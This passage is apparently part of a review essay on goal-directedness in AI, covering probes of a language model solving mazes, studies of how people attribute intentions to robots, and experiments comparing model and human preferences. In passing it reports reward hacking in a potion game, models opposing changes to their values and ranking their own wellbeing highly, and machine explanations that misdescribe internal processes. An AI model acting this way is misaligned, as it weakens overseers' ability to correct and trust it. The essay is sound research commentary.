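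Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. They reasoned that a system that is rarely rewarded has to look further ahead, so training with sparse rewards should make it more goal-directed. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model released in 2023, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment in a solution, and others from only one or ten fragments chosen at random. A classifier given only the models' internal activity learned to tell the two kinds apart, and it still worked on models trained on a different collection of problems. The difference it detected may not be goal-directedness, because a model that learned from one fragment in each solution has not obviously acquired an aim that the others lack.

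*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a failed attempt to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two sorting tasks, and another classifier, given their weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can do the same job. But the weights determine everything that such a network does, so they must contain the information. Anyone could recover it by running the network on examples of both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. The experiment shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but it is weaker evidence about probes, which examine a single network's activity as it works on a problem.

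The paper also raises an objection that no probe can overcome. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no representation of cheese in its head. It would then count as looking for cheese partly because the yellow things around it are cheese. This is a good reason to study a system's internal states and its behaviour together.

### A language model crosses a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural and internal measurements. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, 300 mazes drawn in text. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to dense labyrinths, and the model attempted each one ten times.

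The machine chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest mazes and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. This is good evidence that it was responding to the position of the goal and not to some incidental feature of the layout.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time.

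The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. That would be a small case of a goal from training persisting alongside the one a user had set. A more ordinary explanation is that the model was responding to the instructions themselves, which described at some length how keys open doors and stressed that the player must pick up the key first. A person who had just read them might also have picked up the key in case it was needed.

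To find out what information about the maze the model held internally, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason about its next move. They trained a probe to predict what was in each square from this activity, and combined the predictions into a map. The probe identified around 70 per cent of squares correctly. The map was imprecise, with several squares marked as the goal, and it was poor on walls. But the probe's top prediction for the position of the model or the goal was, on average, less than two steps out, even in the largest mazes.

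The researchers then compared the model's mistakes with what it seemed to believe about the maze. On average across the five maze sizes, 57.9 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers argue that in many of its errors the model was still pursuing its goal but relying on an inaccurate map, like a driver who takes a wrong turn because her map is out of date.

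There are reasons to be careful with this figure. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Errors in the map may also come from the probe rather than the model. The real maze accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with about 87 per cent of moves right in the real maze and 82.5 per cent right according to the map. The map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this looser standard makes any move more likely to count as right.

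The probes also found traces of a plan. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Longer plans were harder to detect. Using the activity before reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map became less accurate after reasoning, falling from about 75 per cent of squares correct to 60 per cent. One interpretation is that the model discards its picture of the maze once it has chosen its next move.

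### Why a readable map may not be a cause

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To show that the model uses its internal map, researchers have to change the map and check whether the model's behaviour changes as a result.

In a first attempt at this, the researchers took pairs of small mazes that differed only in the position of the model or the goal, so that the right move in one was wrong in the other. While the model worked on one maze, they replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded from the other. A network processes text in a sequence of layers, and the researchers tried an early, a middle and a late one. Replacing the activity in just one of these layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all the layers at once did.

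The second result does not show that the model uses the map. Replacing all the activity that represents a maze is very close to showing the model a different maze, in which it would be expected to move differently anyway. The first result has at least two explanations. The model may contain the map without using it, or it may store the same information in many layers, so that it can recover from a change to any one of them. The researchers favour the second explanation, which is plausible, but they describe the causal link as an open challenge. A better test would alter only the recorded position of the goal and then check whether the model moved to the wrong square. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they edited its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the edited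 board.

Even a successful test of this kind would not by itself show that the model was trying to reach the goal square, because a model trying to avoid the square would also need to represent its location. The probes recovered something closer to a belief about the maze, together with a rough idea of the next few steps. Combined with the model's behaviour, this makes it reasonable to say that the model was trying to reach the goal square, at least in the thin sense of a goal. The case would be much weaker if the model had a reason to behave well while the researchers were watching.

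A maze is small, with only a few hundred squares, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. Developers who want to know the goals of a leading model have neither advantage. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if developers could work out the algorithm such a model has learned, they might be able to identify its goals in a way that holds up in new situations, but in 2024 they judged that this work was still in its infancy.

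## How people attribute intentions to robots and to other people

Most people who meet a robot infer its goals from what it does, much as they would with a stranger. To study how they do this, psychologists show people the same act performed by a human and by a robot, and ask them to explain it, rate it or predict what comes next.

The method goes back to a short film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. Two triangles and a small disc move in and out of a box with a side that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described living beings, though presumably none of them believed that a triangle can act on purpose.

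### The same act by a person and a robot

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, drew two possible lessons from earlier research. People may read intentions into anything that moves in the right way, or they may do so more readily the more its body resembles their own. The researchers showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students eight captioned photographs of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman in the photographs shown to 47 students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. Ellis's acts included mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated how intentional each act was from 1 to 7, and then rated seven possible causes, such as a conscious goal or a personality trait.

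On average, the woman's acts scored 4.14 for intention and the robot's 4.16, but the woman's good acts seemed more intentional than the robot's (5.40 against 5.00). The paper contradicts itself about the bad acts, but since the overall averages are almost equal, the robot must have scored higher on those, at roughly 3.3 against 2.9. The students also found a conscious goal a somewhat more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake (2.3 against 1.4 for the woman) or broke the glass (2.5 against 1.6). One explanation is that people know a woman doesn't want a burnt cake but are less sure what a robot wants.

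The students agreed with one another almost as closely about the robot as about the woman. This agreement isn't evidence that they were right, because the experimenters had posed the robot for the photographs and it had not actually burned a cake. The woman was posing too, but we have other reasons to think that people can have intentions. The experiment shows that people share a way of interpreting such scenes and apply it to a humanoid robot with few changes, but it can't show whether any robot has intentions.

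Rating scales also make people answer in words they didn't choose. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle avoided this in 2019 by giving people written descriptions of behaviour and asking them to explain it in their own words. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf set out the distinctions used in this research. If a woman runs across the road, "to catch the bus" explains this by a desire, and "because the bus was coming" by a belief, even though the word "believe" doesn't appear. "Because she is impulsive" gives the background to her reasons, while "because somebody pushed her" gives a cause but no reason.

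De Graaf and Malle found that people explained robots' behavior in the same kinds of ways as humans' behavior, though they used particular kinds of explanation at different rates. Even a mechanical-sounding explanation, such as "The robot turned left because the corridor was blocked," only makes sense if the robot had somehow registered the blockage. People may therefore attribute something like a belief to a robot without saying that it thinks.

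### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) offered participants purely mechanical explanations of a robot's behaviour, which Thellman and colleagues had not offered their students. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot that grasps, points and looks at things. Below each story was a slider between two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour mechanically, for example by calibration, and the other mentally, for example by curiosity. A score of 0 meant a completely mechanical explanation and 100 a completely mental one.

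The average score was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this is significantly above 0, but that is almost inevitable on a scale that starts at 0. The variation between stories is more informative. Average scores ranged from 10 for the most mechanical story to 78 for the most mental one, although the robot was the same and its expression never changed. Of the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Individual answers tended to be near one end of the slider or the other, so people seem to have switched between two ways of seeing the robot more than they settled on something in between.

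This experiment has no human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make one, but participants found it very strange to read about a person in terms of calibrated motors, and the person began to look robotic to them. We therefore can't say how far a score of 41 is from the score a human would get. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed a later version of the test in two further studies and found its structure reliable.

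### Turning down a free gift

Experiments in which people act on the intentions they see provide stronger evidence than ratings on a slider. The psychologist Andrew Vonasch and his colleagues found that people are less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger if the stranger also offers them two dollars to eat it. People don't normally pay others to eat cookies, so those offered the money look for a hidden reason, such as poison. Vonasch calls these imagined drawbacks "phantom costs".

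Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, repeated the experiment with a robot. They showed 466 Americans a picture of either a young man or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, holding a box of cookies. Another 224 people met the man or the robot in person at a university in New Zealand. Both the man and the robot said they had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over. In half of the cases they added the two dollars. The statistical model that Lebrun and colleagues fitted to the answers implies these rates of acceptance:

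| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

Adding money made every offer less attractive, including the robot's. Among the people who met the robot, 7 of the 56 who were offered only a cookie mentioned suspicion when they explained their choice, compared with 28 of the 60 who were also offered money. People online were suspicious of both the robot and the man, but more so of the man. When the offer included money, their average agreement that the robot had hidden reasons rose from 2.84 to 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average for the man rose from 3.32 to 5.08. Few people online accepted the man's offer, partly because more than half of those who saw his picture said they didn't take food from strangers. Far fewer applied this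 rule to the robot.

The paper's title says that people "infer bad intentions", but the intentions they inferred may not have been the robot's. An experimenter was secretly controlling the robot from a nearby table, and some participants suspected that someone was controlling it. A person who fears that a human prankster has tampered with the robot's cookies is attributing malice to the prankster, not to the robot. The people who stopped for the robot may also have been unusual, since Lebrun and colleagues counted 388 people who noticed it and walked on, compared with 17 who noticed the man and walked on.

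*The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) describes a later experiment on where people direct their suspicion. A salesperson or a sales robot offered a car at a discount of about 5 or 85 per cent. When the seller was autonomous, people were more suspicious of both the seller and its manager, but not of the car. So people can suspect both a robot and the humans behind it.

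In a 2026 experiment, 664 Americans imagined a driver looking for a parking space. Either the engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro or one of five robots, ranging from one that barely looks human to a close copy of Ishiguro, points out a free space and, in half of the cases, offers ten dollars to anyone who takes it. The unexplained offer led people to attribute more of a mind to whoever made it, which increased their suspicion. People apparently look for a mind when behaviour breaks a social rule. They don't do this with everything, since most of us would assume that a vending machine that drops two snacks instead of one is broken.

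People were more suspicious of agents that seemed alive or creepy, and less suspicious of agents that seemed friendly or intentional. The result for intentionality looks odd if suspicion depends on seeing intentions. But the intentionality questions also covered whether the agent was rational and intelligent, so a high score may reflect an impression of competence.

People sometimes attribute thoughts to robots that are well beyond the robots' abilities. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man or woman trying to trick Pepper, another humanoid robot, by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. To believe this, a robot would have to understand other people's intentions, which they say robots of this kind arguably can't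 do. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task. This is a correlation, so some other difference between the participants might explain both results.

### Whether people mean what they say

A person who says that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen may not believe that it wants anything. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks, when viewers understand that he is angry but know that he doesn't exist. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri asks which attitude people take towards robots. They might think that the vacuum cleaner really has a desire, or they might be talking about it as they would a cartoon character. They might also be using "wants" as shorthand for something mechanical, or they might never have thought about it. People in any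 of these groups could give the same answer on a questionnaire.

Dennett, whose intentional stance inspired much of this research, holds that it doesn't matter whether people think a robot's desires are real, as long as their predictions are the same. But what people think about this is important for finding out whether they see machine goals as the same kind of thing as their own. Datteri doubts that a person can attribute a desire to a robot without taking some view on whether the desire is real, and he wants researchers to ask people about that view directly.

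Brain imaging provides some indirect evidence. In a 2012 study by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues, people played rock-paper-scissors against what they believed was a human, a robot with a strategy or a random number generator. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human. This suggests that people did not treat the robot as having a mind, even when they believed it was playing to win. However, players have little to interpret in rock-paper-scissors, and later studies have partly revised the result.

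The cookie experiment suggests the opposite. People are unlikely to turn down real money because of a character they consider fictional, so those who refused it in person probably believed that something was wrong, though not necessarily that the robot itself had bad intentions.

Chatbots have no face or hands, but they can talk about themselves, which may be more persuasive. In a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two thirds thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for experience. More frequent users attributed a greater capacity to it. Participants were asked directly what ChatGPT is like, so their answers are harder to dismiss as a manner of speaking. But having experiences is different from having goals, and people might attribute either without the other.

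### What people expect a robot to do next

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that the questionnaires test only half of the intentional stance. They measure whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act sensibly on them, and people can do either without the other.

Two people can attribute the same desire and belief to a robot but expect it to behave differently. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, where its charger is. Both people say that it wants to recharge and knows where the charger is. One assumes that it will do whatever makes sense given that desire, while the other assumes that it follows a fixed rule of heading for the room with the charger whenever it wants to recharge. If somebody has closed the kitchen door but left the long way round through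 the garden open, the first person may expect it to take the long way, and the second may expect it to keep bumping into the door. A questionnaire about beliefs and desires would put both people in the same category.

Psychologists already have a way to test how infants expect something to pursue a goal, and Datteri recommends it as a model. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds a film of a disc that jumped over a wall to reach another disc. With the wall removed, the infants looked longer when the disc still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that they had expected it to take the sensible route. A similar experiment with adults and robots would show how people expect a machine to pursue the goals they see in it.

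People who correctly attribute a goal to a robot should be able to predict what it does in a new situation, but few experiments have tested whether they can. Most experiments instead use staged pictures or short stories, which give people no later behavior to predict. As a result, we know much more about when people see intentions in robots than about how accurate they are or how often seeing intentions helps them.

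### Trust and explanations that sound human

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Páez (2020) argued that the evidence was too thin to show whether people really attribute minds to robots, or whether they trust robots more when they do. A review of earlier experiments had found that trust depended mostly on how well a robot performed. He also warned against applying any single theory of how people understand one another to robots in general, because people use different methods for different purposes even with other humans, and robots are built for very different uses.

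Some of what Páez wrote is dated, because the cookie and parking experiments came later, but his main worry still applies. Many engineers want robots to be easy to understand, and some have built systems that explain their actions in the words a human would have used, without trying to describe how the system reached its decision. Páez says that, in a sense, these engineers have created "lying robots". The explanation makes the robot seem more understandable while the real process stays hidden. A language model can do something similar without being designed to, as Claude did when it inaccurately described how it had done addition.

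Páez doesn't want to ban such explanations. A companion robot may do its job better if its owner never thinks about its software. But a doctor deciding whether the same robot is safe for a depressed patient needs to know how it chooses what to say, and a friendly, human-sounding reason won't help. He notes that a live display of a robot's internal states can show how it decides but makes it harder to think of the robot as having a humanlike mind. How much a designer should reveal about the robot's workings, and how humanlike the robot should seem, depend on what it is for and what could go wrong.

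### When people mistake a machine's goal for a human one

People who attribute a human goal to a machine are likely to assume it has other human goals too. A courier who wants to deliver parcels quickly also wants to keep her job and would hate to run over a child. Her customers can take this for granted. A delivery robot that scores points only for delivering parcels has none of these other goals, even if it drives down the street just as she does.

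Datteri gives the example of a pedestrian deciding whether to step out in front of a driverless car. If she assumes that it wants to avoid hurting her and will act sensibly on that wish, she will expect it to stop. With a human driver, she could look for a nod or for signs that he had seen her. The driverless car might slow down for another reason, without having detected her, and she could easily mistake this for courtesy.

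Thellman and de Graaf warn that people with the wrong picture of a robot may trust its abilities too much. In a 2016 study they cite, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though it had led half of them the wrong way on the trip to the room. The experiment doesn't show exactly what they thought the robot was trying to do. But a person who points the way in a smoke-filled corridor usually wants to get out too, while a robot may not have that goal.

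People can also see ill will where there is none. A patient who suspects a robot's motives might refuse the medicine it brings, much as people refused the cookie. Someone who thinks a robot broke her vase out of spite may blame the robot and never ask the manufacturer how the robot weighs breakages against speed, leaving the fault in every other robot of the same model.

Lebrun and colleagues suggest designing robots so that they arouse less suspicion. This would help when the suspicion is mistaken. But a buyer has good reason to suspect a problem with a car at 85 per cent off, whether a robot or a person is selling it, and a friendlier-looking robot might stop her from asking what is wrong with the car.

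## Direct comparisons of the goals and preferences of people and language models

Researchers can test whether language models want roughly what people want by giving both the same choices. Most comparisons of people and models assign a task and record who does it better, which is evidence about ability. A few let the participants choose their own goals.

### Six potions to choose from

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people who had already played a computer game about alchemy. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On every turn, the player chooses a potion, picks ingredients and sees whether the flask fills. A random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of success for a two-ingredient potion and a 1 in 24 chance for a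 four-ingredient one.

Players spent 12 practice turns on potions that the experimenters assigned, then 144 turns on potions they chose themselves. The experimenters then had them brew each potion four times as a test. Players hadn't been told about the test or offered any reward for learning the recipes, so those who tried to learn all six did so largely for their own reasons.

Each model played a text version of the game 50 times, with access to a record of all its earlier turns. Four of the models were general-purpose, and the fifth, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people.

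Three measures describe the goals that players chose. Ease is the share of turns on which a player chose a two-ingredient potion. Repetition is how often a player chose the same potion as on the turn before. Entropy measures how widely a player spread her choices, and is the sum of −p ln p over all six potions, where p is the share of turns she spent on each. A player who always chose the same potion would score 0, and one who divided her turns equally among all six would score the maximum, ln 6, or about 1.79. People averaged 1.67, slightly more than the 1.61 a player would score by dividing her turns equally among five potions.

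| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 68% | 7% | 26% |
| Correct on the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Chose an easy potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |
| Repeated the last potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

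While learning, GPT-5 filled the flask more than twice as often as people did, because it found one recipe, usually an easy one, and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17 per cent, which a player who knew exactly one of the six recipes would get. Qwen3 did much the same. People spent many turns failing at potions they had not yet worked out, which lowered their scores during the game but raised them on the test.

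Molinaro and colleagues call the models' behaviour reward hacking, but GPT-5 may not have done anything wrong. Its instructions explained how to make potions without saying whether to make as many as possible or to learn every recipe. If the goal was to make as many as possible, it played very well. The people had played as "apprentices", which may have hinted that they should learn, but the models' instructions did not include that word. However, when a later model, GPT-5.4, played through a web browser with the same instructions as the people, it chose easy potions 93 per cent of the time, repeated itself 84 per cent of the time and scored 18 per cent on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had already failed.

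Claude's results may reflect its competence more than its goals. Its favourite potion was the first on the list in every run, and it rarely found the recipe. In most runs it chose only easy potions and in many others only hard ones, probably depending on which came first, although its overall rate of 62 per cent for easy potions looks similar to people's. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate during learning rose from 7 to 45 per cent.

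Gemini was the exception. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, and like them it sometimes worked through all six potions in turn. It also learned the recipes almost perfectly. Its choices were still somewhat less spread out than people's.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them play better, but it didn't make most of them behave more like people. GPT-5's score rose to 99 per cent during learning but only 32 per cent on the test, and it repeated itself even more. Gemini's repetition fell to 30 per cent, well below the human figure. Telling the models to act as university students earning course credit had little effect on GPT-5 and again made Gemini less repetitive than people. Even Centaur, which was meant to imitate people, switched potions far more often than they did.

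A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time, and lost what they had collected if they switched to another. People tend to persist too long in this game. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude changed its goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. A model that matches people in this game also makes their mistake, and the researchers note that a difference from human goals is not always a fault. They also can't rule out that Gemini's training data included the published human data.

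They acknowledge that these are small, artificial games and that other models may behave differently. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Newer models have replaced all five, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiment with current ones yet. The experiment is good evidence that those models were poor stand-ins for people who choose their own goals, but it doesn't show how today's models would choose a research project or a career for somebody.

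### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each question offered two outcomes, labelled "A" and "B", and the model had to choose one. Because models often favour one letter, the researchers also swapped the order of the outcomes, generally asking each question ten times in each order. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked those that would be most informative.

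They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average, μ(x), with a spread of σ(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the spreads make the denominator equal to 1. If a model chooses a kayak over $10 in 84 per cent of its answers, the kayak's utility is 1 higher than that of the $10, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If it chooses a parrot over the kayak in 69 per cent, the parrot's utility is 0.5 higher than the kayak's, because Φ(0.5) is 0.69. If we set the utility of the $10 at 0, the kayak's is 1 and the parrot's is 1.5.

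We didn't use the model's choice between the parrot and the $10 to find these numbers, but they predict that it will choose the parrot with probability Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent of the time. If it does, the three numbers summarise its choices well. If it usually takes the $10, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities can fit them. With thousands of answers the fit is never perfect, so the researchers looked for the utilities that fit best overall and checked them against answers they had held back.

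The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them less than 1 per cent of the time. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

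This part of the work has held up fairly well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the answers they had left out of the fitting.

### Ten lives for one

Some of the utilities were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. Its utilities also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, although they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

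Nobody asked GPT-4o for a rate of exchange. The researchers asked it to choose between saving various numbers of people from various countries, and then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are numbers that depend on the country. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives.

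But if a were only 0.1, a lead of 0.23 would produce the same rate of ten to one. With the spreads from the parrot example, such a model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 59 per cent of the time, and would choose to save ten Japanese people rather than one only 59 per cent of the time. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong bias, or from a slight bias in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives. Either would be bad in a machine that allocates ambulances, but only the strong bias would resemble a considered view about whose life matters more.

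### When the question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the same countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which made it lean one way or the other, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

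GPT-4o may treat all lives equally, and its forced answers may be an artifact of the format. Alternatively, it may have a slight bias but have learned to express equality whenever it can, even though its forced choices reveal the bias. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Results from the five-point scale don't establish which interpretation is right, but they do show that the bias disappears when the model has an easy way to avoid it.

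*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also found that neutral answers were common. In the study, 24 models compared values such as truthfulness and privacy, and could answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. The remaining answers were more informative than forced ones. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the values it ranked highly and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 once the neutral answers were excluded. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models seem to have a few firm preferences and many others that exist only because the models were forced to choose.

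Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's choices. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Variations such as asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", or describing the dilemma instead of naming it, had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. Other choices vary less. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models choosing between a reward now and a reward later. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 points but barely affected others. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a prompt that led a model to favour the first of two names was likely to have the same effect with cities, and commands seemed to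 make models favour the first option more than other wordings did.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long stretches of computer code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. But the model still had to choose one of two options in every version, so the checks do not answer the objection about neutrality.

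Their reply about order is better. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in either order, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Always answering "A" apparently meant that it was indifferent between the options. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the utilities fit better. This explains why order can affect close decisions without making every preference meaningless. The explanation is harder to apply to the trolley problem, where few people would call the choice a matter of indifference.

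The link between capability and consistency also depends partly on these habits. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between questions to answer and found that the more capable ones had fewer circular preferences. The trend was similar when the models chose between professional tasks, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance without the models that most strongly favoured one position.

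### Whether people would pass the same tests

People often fail tests of consistency. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The programme with a certain outcome was chosen by 72 per cent of students when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same result. Khan and colleagues based several of their variations on changes known to affect people's answers, such as asking them to rate two candidates together or separately.

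A model does not necessarily lack preferences just because its answers change with the wording. However, Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes of format, such as reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test than counting circular preferences in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. They tested seven fairly small models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. All of them broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when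 the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. A group of people can have circular preferences in this way. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. One ranks the options Thai, Greek, Indian; another ranks them Greek, Indian, Thai; and the third ranks them Indian, Thai, Greek. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer Thai to Greek, two prefer Greek to Indian, and two prefer Indian to Thai. A model that has learned from millions of authors might behave like such a group.

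For the moral dilemmas, explaining a model's choices took from one ranking, for Gemma 4 31B, to nearly five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method becomes unreliable at around five. Explaining the human choices took about 2.6. The human figure doesn't show how consistent any one person is, because it comes from the pooled answers of many people, while each model's figure comes from asking the same model repeatedly. A ranking also doesn't always represent a set of values. It took almost five rankings to explain one small model's answers about which American cities have more people, presumably because the model was confused about the cities.

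Nobody has yet given a large group of people the 500-outcome test and compared each person's results with a model's. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no human baseline. So although models' preferences are often fragile, we can't say that they are generally less consistent than an individual person's.

### Choosing differently and wanting something

A model can choose differently from people without wanting anything of its own. GPT-5 brewed the same potion for most of the game, and the simplest explanation is that it kept doing what had worked. Some training teaches models to seek reward, but this game can't show whether GPT-5's training did. A model might also have wants of its own that are ordinary by human standards.

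Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of wants in models by having them choose tasks and then do the ones they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a certain number of items or twice as many. More capable models tended to choose the smaller number more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. In another experiment, models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produced when told to write whatever they liked, mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention.

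The researchers conclude that models have "private" preferences, which nobody deliberately trained and which serve neither their makers nor their users. The models' choices do seem stable, and each had a small consequence. But the researchers built the favourite questions from the models' own free writing, so this result may show little more than that models return to the same topics whether or not they have a choice of questions. People also dislike tedious tasks such as converting temperatures, so if models do too, they may have picked this up from human writing.

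Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. If a piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of people it favoured, and others low. Other language models then judged the work without being told which outcome the sponsor would fund.

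The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Larger differences in utility did not change this, nor did giving the models time to reason about the essays. The models could do better, however, as the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped.

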